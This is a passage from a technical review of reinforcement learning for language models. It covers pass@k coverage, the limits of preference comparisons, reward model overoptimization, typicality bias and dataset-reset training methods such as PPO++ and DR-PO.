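In a hypothetical example, a policy has two strategies. Strategy A solves 60% of the problems, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the policy starts by using each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%. If training raises the use of A to 90%, pass@1 increases to 58% because A solves more problems. But pass@4 drops to 74% because the policy now rarely tries B, the only strategy that solves the other 40%.

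Liu shows that if every strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower success somewhere. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning can't expand the range of problems a model can solve, but that conclusion assumes the strategies are fixed. Real training changes the parameters that produce them, so it might improve a strategy or combine two into a new one. Liu's model plausibly explains how the curves come to cross, but it can't establish that they always will.

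### Primacy bias

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in what the network learned before reinforcement learning. Primacy bias is the tendency to keep relying on features learned early, even when a new problem needs different ones. The researchers first worked with small image classifiers, on data such as handwritten digits, so that they could control the whole process. During pretraining, some classes were much more common than others. With ten classes, the skew in their main experiment made the most common class about 16 times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained the networks with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the correct label.

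Pass@k fell when this second stage concentrated on common classes or used all classes equally. When it concentrated on rare classes, pass@k rose at first, then declined as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones did not lose coverage.

Nguyen and colleagues report a similar trade-off in language models. Training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems brought modest overall gains and most expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but prolonged training on them eventually made it forget easier ones. The trained models' parameters often stayed so close to their starting values that a linear approximation around those values reproduced the models' behavior well. The practical lesson is to train on hard problems long enough to change the model's features, while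 checking that it can still solve the easy ones.

The image experiment is better evidence about rigid features and forgetting than about search, because a classifier has only a handful of labels to choose from, whereas a language model attempting a hard proof may never produce a correct one. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task that their starting model never solved. Dr. GRPO failed on it, and so did methods that gave denser rewards, assigned credit more finely or encouraged diversity. Mixing in easier versions of the task got learning started. So easy problems may crowd out hard ones that the model sometimes solves, but they may provide the only usable signal when it never solves the hard ones.

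### Training runs that widen coverage

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) present the clearest contrary evidence in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy in three separate ways, using GRPO alone, fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GRPO after fine-tuning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, which is the usual sharpening. GRPO applied directly to the pretrained model raised both. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct GRPO raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%.

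Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning itself, constrains exploration, but the final scores make that conclusion less striking. For copies with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, direct GRPO reached about the same pass@32 as fine-tuning alone and as fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32, so the later GRPO stage had more room to lower it. The starting copies also couldn't reliably follow instructions to answer a question and needed eight worked examples in the prompt, so part of the gain from direct GRPO may reflect learning how to give an answer. Thirty-two attempts is also below much of the range in which Yue and colleagues found that starting models outperformed their RL-trained versions.

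Results were weaker on harder problems. A February version of the study, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports that on MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5% to 10% but never matched fine-tuning. In the later version, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly math and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap, but increasing the model size to 4 billion parameters did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

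When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on an average of 23 correct solutions per problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat both forms of reinforcement learning on GSM8K at pass@8 and pass@32. The dataset contained ways of reaching the answer that the model didn't produce in its own samples. Among methods that used one solution per problem, they got the best pass@32 by averaging the gradients from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at every step.

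Sun, Cao and colleagues directly tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a new algorithm, and concluded that it can, but only with the right training recipe. Together with the results on weighting, this makes it unlikely that the starting model's abilities always limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, though it doesn't make standard recipes any better at exceeding those abilities.

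### What pass@k leaves out

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that always gives the same proof when it succeeds therefore gets the same score as one that succeeds equally often but alternates among ten different proofs. The second model may be more likely to solve a related problem on which the usual proof fails, but pass@k on the original problem doesn't measure this.

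Rath and colleagues found this gap in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on the shortest correct response out of eight samples. The number of different answers per problem fell by 1.30 with GRPO and rose by 0.56 with fine-tuning. Much of that difference arose because GRPO made fewer mistakes, which are the source of different answers. But even among correct solutions, GRPO's wording was about 15% less varied. Pass@32 did not detectably differ, at 96.9% for GRPO and 97.2% for fine-tuning. Pass@1 was higher for GRPO, at 63.4% compared with 57.1%.

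Comparing two trained models can also mislead. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, both GRPO and fine-tuning lowered pass@1 relative to the starting model, but GRPO scored higher than fine-tuning because it lowered it less.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, but it is not a reliable substitute for measuring how diverse the outputs are. Rath and colleagues saw entropy fall under GRPO but note that it rose in experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Decugis and colleagues' runs, outputs were less diverse when entropy was higher.

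The choice of test problems can hide or exaggerate progress. According to *MATH-Beyond* (2025), starting models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts, which leaves almost no problems on which a trained model could show new ability. The paper therefore offers a benchmark of problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with many attempts.

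Picking out newly solved problems after the fact creates the opposite error. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the starting model and the trained model both failed eight problems in all 16 attempts, while a third setup solved each at least once. The third setup's accuracy on those eight was 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% with 256 attempts because the selection had favored problems where the setup got lucky. The paper does not count them as evidence of new ability.

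### How much carries over to preferences

Except for Kirk and colleagues' study, all these measurements come from training with checkable rewards, so they apply to preference learning only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for effects caused by shared parameters, because RLHF updates the same kind of network, often with the same algorithms. In either setting, an update that improves responses to common requests could make responses to unusual ones worse.

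It is weaker for problems that the model never solves. GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong answers, but a reward model usually gives two different summaries at least slightly different scores, so the policy nearly always has something to learn from, even if all the summaries are mediocre. The policy then moves toward the best of them and the reward curve keeps rising, so training doesn't visibly stall.

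Graded rewards also bring back the near-ties that the coverage collapse theorem requires, and near-ties are probably common among summaries. None of the pass@k experiments tests this case.

Matrenok and colleagues use a measure that could apply here, max@k, the expected reward of the best of $k$ responses. In preference training, though, the reward would normally come from a reward model, and choosing the highest-scoring of hundreds of responses also favors those that the reward model scores too highly. A convincing test would have people compare the best responses from the starting model with the best from the trained one.

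## What can comparisons not tell the learner?

Preference training rarely lacks a signal, but whether that signal improves responses depends on the comparisons it comes from. Those comparisons leave out a lot of information, especially about responses that are both rare and unusually good.

### Two poor responses

Suppose the only comparison for the Reddit post about the first date is between a summary that leaves out the date and a garbled one. The labeler picks the one without the date. This comparison shows which summary is better, but not whether it is good, because the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It also gives no direct evidence about any summary the labeler didn't see.

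Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turn this into a limit on any learner. In their model, every possible response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and someone picks $M$ pairs for labeling without knowing the rewards. A response that appears in no pair keeps the average expected reward whatever the labels are, so the learner can do no better than choose the best response that was compared. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, the expected gain over the average is at most

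$$s\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

With $p = 1$, the ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37%.

In practice, the rewards of different responses aren't independent. A reward model that has learned from other posts that readers want a summary to include the central fact may correctly score a summary unlike any it has seen. Comparisons between poor responses can therefore teach the model something about good ones, but this is extrapolation, and the labels don't show whether it is correct. The bound also doesn't cover learners that use earlier labels to choose new pairs. Such a learner can compare the winner of one pair with a better response, but it needs a way to choose that response.

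### Lopsided comparisons

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is most informative when the two responses have similar rewards. As the reward gap $z$ grows, the better response's win rate approaches 100% and the logistic curve flattens, since its slope is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$.

| Reward gap | Win rate of the better response | Slope | 1 / slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
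| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The last column shows how a small error in the estimated win rate affects the estimated reward gap, where the error is about $1/\text{slope}$ times as large. If the win rate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimated gap is off by 0.004 when the responses have equal rewards and by about 0.15 when the true gap is 5. At a true gap of 10, the same error leaves the gap almost undetermined.

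Theorists summarize the worst case in a constant, $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest slope over all gaps that can occur. If rewards span a range $R$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|z| \le R}\, \sigma'(z)} = e^{R} + 2 + e^{-R}$$

which is about 150 for a range of 5 and 22,000 for a range of 10. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee in which the number of comparisons grows with $\kappa^2$, a factor of about 22,600 for a range of 5 and 485 million for a range of 10. The guarantee for dataset reset, in Chang, Zhan and colleagues' *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), contains $\kappa$ as well.

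This factor reflects a real difficulty and is not just an artifact of the proof. If a weak, a good and an excellent summary have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, the good one loses to the weak one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the excellent one loses to it about once in 22,000. If each is compared with the weak summary 1,000 times, there is a 68% chance that both win every time, in which case the labels don't show which is better. When the two are compared directly, the excellent summary wins 88% of the time, and ten comparisons would put it ahead with a probability above 99%.

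So the choice of opponent matters a great deal, and the starting model is often a poor choice. Once the policy has improved, it beats the starting model almost every time, so the results barely distinguish a good policy from an excellent one.

### Replacing the opponent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm around this observation in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The algorithm, Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO), uses the starting model as the first opponent. In each round, the current policy generates one response, the opponent generates another, and a labeler picks the better one. The policy then trains on the DPO loss plus a bonus for its own predicted win rate against the opponent. After a fixed number of rounds, the policy becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats about $R$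 times.

The proof depends on a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. Let $y$ be the policy's response, $y'$ the opponent's and $y^\star$ the best possible. If $y$ is at most one point better than $y'$, then

$$r(y^\star) - r(y) \;\le\; 20R\,\big[P(y^\star \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The shortfall in reward is then at most $20R$ times the shortfall in win rate, so the factor grows linearly with the reward range instead of exponentially. If $y$ is more than one point better than $y'$, the inequality may fail, but the policy has already gained more than a point on its opponent. The improved policy then becomes the new opponent, and the next interval starts from that higher level. About $R$ replacements are enough to cross the whole range.

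Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine preferences and $R$ is the reward range. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first such bound that is polynomial in the reward range, which answers a question that Xie and colleagues had left open. $R^7$ still grows quickly. For a range of 10, it is 10 million, compared with 485 million for $\kappa^2$, and for a range of 20, it is 1.3 billion, compared with about $2 \times 10^{17}$. The comparison is rough because Zhan and colleagues' bound is for a fixed dataset, but it suggests that the new bound's advantage is very large only when some responses are far better than others.

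The result assumes that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. It also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix replaces this with a more general measure of complexity. The KL divergence from the starting model to the best policy must be moderate, and each update must solve its optimization problem exactly, which a few gradient steps on a language model don't guarantee.

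The linearity assumption may matter. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same win-rate target but assume that rewards, rather than win probabilities, are linear in the features. Their confidence bounds are again inversely proportional to the smallest slope. Wu and colleagues' bound for learning without a bonus also has a separate factor that is exponential in the inverse of the KL coefficient. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a different term from that bound but keeps this factor, which it gives as $e^{2/\beta}$.

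Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model in place of human labelers. On held-out prompts, with the same reward model as judge, SE-POPO's final win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, the active-exploration method from Xie and colleagues' paper, and 72.4% for online DPO. The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, where the length-adjusted scores were 40.1 for SE-POPO, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. However, the team had chosen the size of the exploration bonus by performance on AlpacaEval, and DPO has no bonus to tune.

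The tested version also omits the part of the theory that removes the exponential. Both responses come from the current policy, so no opponent stays fixed over an interval. The experiments therefore provide modest evidence for the bonus and hardly test the scheme for replacing opponents.

A smaller experiment bears more directly on the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues ran online DPO with both responses drawn from the latest policy, and again with one drawn from the starting model. After the second round, win rates against the starting model were almost identical, at 87.0% and 86.8%, but average reward was −3.35 with the latest policy as the opponent and −4.09 with the starting model. After the third round, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. The published table lists the higher third-round reward under the starting model, but this contradicts both the accompanying text and the paper's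 main results, so the two entries are probably swapped. If so, reward rose to −0.02 with the latest policy as the opponent and only to −2.63 with the starting model. We would expect this from the flat part of the curve, where a policy can keep beating a weak opponent without getting much better.

### Responses the data doesn't cover

Even well-matched comparisons reveal little about responses far from those in the dataset. Zhan and colleagues ask what a fixed dataset has to contain for a learner to match some target policy. Their answer is that, in general, it has to cover the target's responses as wholes. They measure this by

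$$C_{\text{whole}} = \max_{y}\; \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the dataset. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees a reward at every step, can manage with a weaker condition. The dataset only has to contain each action the target takes, in the state where it takes it.

An invented example shows why that isn't enough for comparisons. Each response has one of two openings and one of two endings, and its reward is the sum of the rewards of its parts. The dataset contains only two combinations, opening 1 with ending 2 and opening 2 with ending 1, and labelers split evenly between them. If opening 1 and ending 1 are each worth one point and the other parts nothing, the unseen combination of opening 1 with ending 1 earns two points, the highest possible reward. If opening 2 and ending 2 are the valuable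 parts instead, the same combination earns nothing, the lowest possible reward. Labelers would split evenly in both cases, so more comparisons of the same two combinations couldn't show which case is true, but a separate score for each part would.

Each part in this example makes up half the data, so step-by-step coverage looks fine. But Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps can be exponentially better than coverage of whole responses. If each step is covered to within a factor of 2, a 40-step response may be covered only to within a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. The two measures agree for a language model, because the state contains everything written so far. Covering the last token in its state therefore means covering the whole response, and having the right pieces in the wrong contexts doesn't help.

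Thin coverage can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. Zhan and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can bring the error below the order of $\sqrt{(C_{\text{whole}}-1)/N}$ with $N$ comparisons. If the target policy always writes a response that makes up one in 10,000 of the responses in the dataset, reducing the error to 0.1 takes on the order of a million comparisons.

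In the worst case, the reward function can assign any value to any response. If rewards follow simpler rules, the coverage requirement can be much weaker. For example, if a summary earned fixed amounts for mentioning the beach and the first date, a learner could work out both amounts from summaries that mention only one, provided the data varied them separately. Large reward models do generalize to some extent, but nobody can write down the family of rules they follow, so we can't use the theory to work out how much coverage they need. The guarantee for a later algorithm, in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still assumes whole-response coverage.

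Zhan and colleagues' method handles gaps in the data with pessimism. It keeps every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference set of responses. It must use advantages rather than rewards because comparisons only determine differences in reward. The method avoids responses that only seem good, but it also avoids good responses that the data doesn't cover, which exploration is meant to find.

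### Searching into the reward model's mistakes

A policy trained without such caution tends to find the reward model's errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score, although readers would dislike it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples will pick such a response 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 samples the figure is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Drawing more samples also makes it more likely that an equally rare but brilliant response will appear, but the reward model can't distinguish the two if it scores both highly.

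Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve has the form

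$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. The gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and further optimization makes the responses worse.

Skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Longer responses are often preferred even when they aren't better, but correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

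The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model the gain is limited by the KL budget $K$ as well as by the data, and it grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the starting model writes a response once in $n$ samples, a policy that always writes that response has a KL divergence of $\log n$ from the starting model. Under these assumptions, $M$ relevant comparisons therefore justify searching for responses as rare as about one in $M$, at most. Searching for rarer ones brings no further expected gain and risks a loss if the reward model is imperfect.

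To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which picking the top-scoring response gave the highest gold reward. With noiseless labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in $M$ explained at most 57%.

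The experiment is strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment also involved no people and no policy training. It only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model.

The KL penalty guards against overoptimization, but it also limits exploration. A weaker penalty lets the policy reach rarer responses, which are the ones the reward model has the least evidence about. New labels on the responses the policy has begun to write can ease this conflict, but only if the reward model is trained on them.

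### When raters prefer the familiar

New labels only help if the labelers' choices track quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and model the reward behind people's choices as

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + u(x,y)$$

plus a noise term. Here $u$ is how good the response really is, the reference policy is a pretrained model whose probabilities stand in for how typical a text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is positive, a rare response loses reward just for being rare. A better response will score below a more common one whenever its true advantage is smaller than $\alpha$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is.

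Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 exaggerates the starting model's tendencies. If the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes ten times as often as the other, an exponent of 2 raises that to a hundred times. This happens even if the reward model learns people's choices perfectly and training finds the exact optimum.

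To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model measured typicality. At 0.57, a response whose log-probability per token is lower by 1 would win 36% of comparisons against an equally correct one, instead of half. In other preference datasets, people preferred the more probable response 54% to 62% of the time.

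These estimates don't show how strong the sharpening is in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 40-token response, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.014 in the formula. The exponent $\gamma$ would then be 1.14 with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and 2.4 with a coefficient of 0.01. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other ways. Typical wording may be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to find it more helpful.

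Other work casts doubt on how much of the loss of variety comes from preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, as both writers and judges of short stories. Training made the stories more predictable to an unrelated model, by 7% to 9% per token in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. Nearly all of that change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. When the models judged which story was better, their estimated preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point after training, though ten prompts are too few to rule out an increase of a few points. Because the judges were models, the study doesn't show whether human raters prefer predictable stories.

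*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage at which variety shrinks also differs between model families, and that some models' output is more varied than the text they are meant to match. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a task required options to be equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, and traces this to training for instruction following. Typicality bias therefore plausibly contributes to the loss of variety, but it is probably not the only cause.

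A labeler's bias may matter more when models supply the labels, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that AI judges favor responses from their own model family, and that accounting for each response's probability under the judge model reduces this preference by 61%. The paper leaves open whether probability is the cause. If it is, a policy trained on labels from a related model would have an extra incentive to keep producing responses like those it already writes.

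### Is it the search or the score?

A policy that settles on mediocre responses may have failed to find better ones, or the reward model may score the better ones lower. To tell which, researchers can take a response that the policy never writes but that people prefer to its usual one, such as an expert's summary, and score both with the reward model. If the expert's summary scores higher, the policy has failed to find better responses, and more samples, a better starting point or an exploration bonus could help. If it scores lower, better exploration against the same reward model won't help, because training would make the summary rarer even if the policy came across it.

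Experiments with checkable rewards mostly test how well a method searches for correct answers. When a program reliably recognizes a correct answer, a problem stays unsolved after training because the model failed to find or learn the answer, not because the reward was wrong. An exploration method that works on math problems may therefore still do harm with a learned reward, if it is equally good at finding the reward model's mistakes.

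The remedy for a wrong score also depends on its source. If the reward model has misjudged an unfamiliar kind of response, comparisons that include such responses can correct it. If raters undervalue unfamiliar text, more of the same comparisons will only teach the reward model their bias more precisely. The expert-summary test would also miss this bias, because it relies on the same kind of judgment. Detecting the bias requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on first impressions, such as whether readers of a summary can answer questions about the original post.

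## What is dataset reset, and why should it help?

Dataset reset remedies failed search by letting the policy train close to good responses that it would almost never reach from the prompt.

### A response made of ten choices

Suppose a response consists of ten two-way choices, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A policy that chooses at random from the prompt finds that sequence once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tries. Now suppose a dataset contains the rewarded sequence, and each try starts from a uniformly chosen point along it, with anywhere from zero to nine correct choices already in place. With $j$ choices left, a random policy succeeds with probability $2^{-j}$, so its average success rate is

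$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} 2^{-j} = \frac{1}{10}\left(1 - \frac{1}{1024}\right) \approx 0.0999$$

or about 10%, roughly a hundred times the rate from the prompt.

Half of these successes come from tries with one choice left, so the policy learns the last choice first. At that point the reward depends only on that choice. The signal for the first choice is much weaker, because getting it right only raises the chance of a reward from zero to 1 in 512. But once the policy has learned the last choice, its success rate from every earlier point doubles, and the second-to-last choice becomes as easy to learn as the last one was.

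| Choices left at the start | Random policy | After learning the last choice | After learning the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 (the prompt) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Average over all ten starting points | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The advantage grows quickly with length. If one success teaches the policy every choice it made in that try, each of the $N$ choices takes at most $2N$ tries on average, because one try in $N$ starts at the last choice the policy hasn't yet learned, and half of those succeed. The whole sequence then takes at most $2N^2$ tries on average, or 200 for ten choices and 3,200 for forty. When every try starts from the prompt, the first success alone takes about 1,024 tries for ten choices and a trillion for forty.

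A language model does much better than chance at each token, but the effect is similar. If a policy has an 80% chance of choosing the right token each time, it completes a 40-token summary correctly about once in 7,500 tries when it starts from the prompt, and about once in 10 tries when it starts from a random point along the summary.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2025), in *UFT*, prove that any method that learns only from attempts started at the prompt can need exponentially many of them. For $H$ choices with $B$ options each, such a method must explore at least $B^H/4$ complete answers on some problem before it succeeds half the time. Their own method starts from partial solutions and needs a number of samples that grows like $B H^5 \log B$. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than $B^H/4$ only beyond about 26 two-way choices. Their method also trains the policy to imitate the partial solution,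 so its guarantee doesn't come from resets alone.

In the ten-choice example, the policy only has to memorize one sequence, but a useful model has to handle prompts with different answers. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes an artificial task in which the right choices depend on the prompt. Standard reinforcement learning earned almost no reward on it, but a policy learned the task when it started from partial solutions that were gradually shortened during training.

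### Restarts before language models

Theorists studied restarts long before anyone applied them to text. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a line of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a random policy takes about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. In another example, with only two states, learning in one state reduces the share of time the policy spends in the other from 20% to about one in ten million, and average reward hardly improves for a long time. Like the coverage collapse theorem, this example involves no sampling noise.

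Kakade and Langford's remedy is to let the learner start from states drawn from a fixed *restart distribution*. They prove a guarantee on the quality of the final policy, which is weak if an optimal policy often visits states that the restart distribution rarely supplies. They suggest choosing the distribution using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. A dataset of good responses can provide such knowledge.

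A year later, Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues turned the backward order of learning into an algorithm in *Policy search by dynamic programming*. It finds the best rule for the last step, using states typical of that step, then does the same for the step before, and so on back to the start. In one experiment, the states came from an existing controller for a two-legged walking robot. The new controller's cost per step was 31% lower, so the policy that supplies the states can be worse than the policy learned from them.

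The ten-choice example is a small version of the "blind cliff walk", a toy problem that Salimans and Chen (2018) used in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. They also applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one demonstration that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent began practicing near the end of the demonstration, and its starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point on. After about 50 billion frames, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500, partly by collecting diamonds that the demonstration had missed.

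The method worked much less well on some other games, including Gravitar and Pitfall. When the agent started from an earlier point, it generally couldn't reach exactly the same later states as the demonstration, so it had to generalize from similar ones. A language model can return exactly to a stored prefix, but when it writes its own opening, it too ends up with text that the dataset doesn't contain. Salimans and Chen also found that the demonstration helped only if they moved the starting point back gradually. Hosu and Rebedea's earlier method had started from demonstration states without such a schedule.

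### PPO++: a guide writes the first part

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) brought restarts to RLHF with PPO++. A guide model writes a response to the prompt, PPO++ picks a point inside it, and the policy in training continues from there. A set fraction of attempts start this way, and the others start from the prompt as in ordinary PPO. The paper's theoretical support is Kakade and Langford's result, with the guide's partial responses as the restart states. If the guide often visits the states that an optimal policy would visit, and the trained policy has little room left to improve in the states it practises in, then the trained policy is close to optimal.

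In the experiments, the guide was the fine-tuned starting model, sampled with its least likely tokens excluded. This makes PPO++ easy to run, because RLHF already keeps a copy of the starting model for the KL penalty. But the guide adds little new at the start of training, when it and the policy are the same model. In the ten-choice example, a random policy that continues from a random prefix still succeeds once in 1,024 tries. The guide's prefixes matter more later, when they keep the policy training in states it no longer visits by itself.

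This may be why the gains were small. With a Llama 2 model as judge, PPO++'s summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 55.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for PPO. When each policy generated eight summaries per post and the reward model selected one, the figures were 60.3% and 57.5%. These results come from one training run per method.

Prefixes can also come from the policy itself. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) takes them from earlier versions of the policy, on the grounds that every partial response is a valid state to restart from.

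### DR-PO, line by line

A 2024 paper by Chang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind PPO++, replaces the guide with stored responses. The method is called Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO), and it works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the human comparisons, exactly as in ordinary RLHF, and set the policy equal to the starting model.
2. Draw a prompt and a stored response to it from a dataset. The response doesn't need a preference label.
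3. Cut the response at a random point and keep the first part.
4. Let the current policy write the rest.
5. Score the result with the reward model, and apply the usual KL penalty to the tokens that the policy wrote.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the batch is full, then update the policy with PPO or another policy-gradient method. Start a new batch with the updated policy.

Suppose the stored response is the summary "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and the cut falls after "tomorrow". One continuation might ask for tips, and another might digress into how the two people met. Both summaries have the same opening, so any difference in their scores must come from the endings. The update makes the tokens of the better ending more likely in that state.

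The batch contains only the tokens the policy wrote, so DR-PO doesn't directly train the policy to copy the prefix. The policy learns about openings from the tries where the cut comes early. If it has already learned to finish well, a good early token will lead to a high score more often, as in the ten-choice example.

The case for this design depends on where the stored responses come from, which Chang and colleagues' paper describes in more than one way. The abstract bases its case on responses that labelers preferred. Sun (2024) similarly argues that preference data supplies states more relevant to what people want, in *The Role of Dataset Reset in Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on an early version of the method. However, the paper's theory assumes unlabeled samples from the starting model, and its summarization experiments use summaries written by people. A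 person's summary is much more likely than the model's own samples to begin in a way that the model almost never would.

### What changes from PPO, and what it costs

DR-PO differs from PPO only in where generation starts, so it is identical to PPO if no generation uses a reset. The reward model, penalty and update can stay the same, and all of PPO's settings also stayed the same in the summarization experiments.

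DR-PO needs no extra computation or memory. In the published code, the model still processes the prefix one token at a time, but the program rules out every token except the one in the dataset. A reset therefore takes about as much computation as generating the same number of tokens freely. However, the method needs complete stored responses to the prompts it trains on. These already existed for Reddit summarization, where each of about 117,000 training posts had a human-written summary.

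A less obvious drawback is that training no longer matches use. People give the model a prompt and expect it to write the whole response, but DR-PO mostly trains it to finish partial responses. In the theoretical version, only one in $H$ attempts starts from the bare prompt, where $H$ is the maximum length of a response. In the published code, each reset keeps at least the first token of the human summary. The main results use a reset on every attempt, so the policy is never trained to choose the first token.

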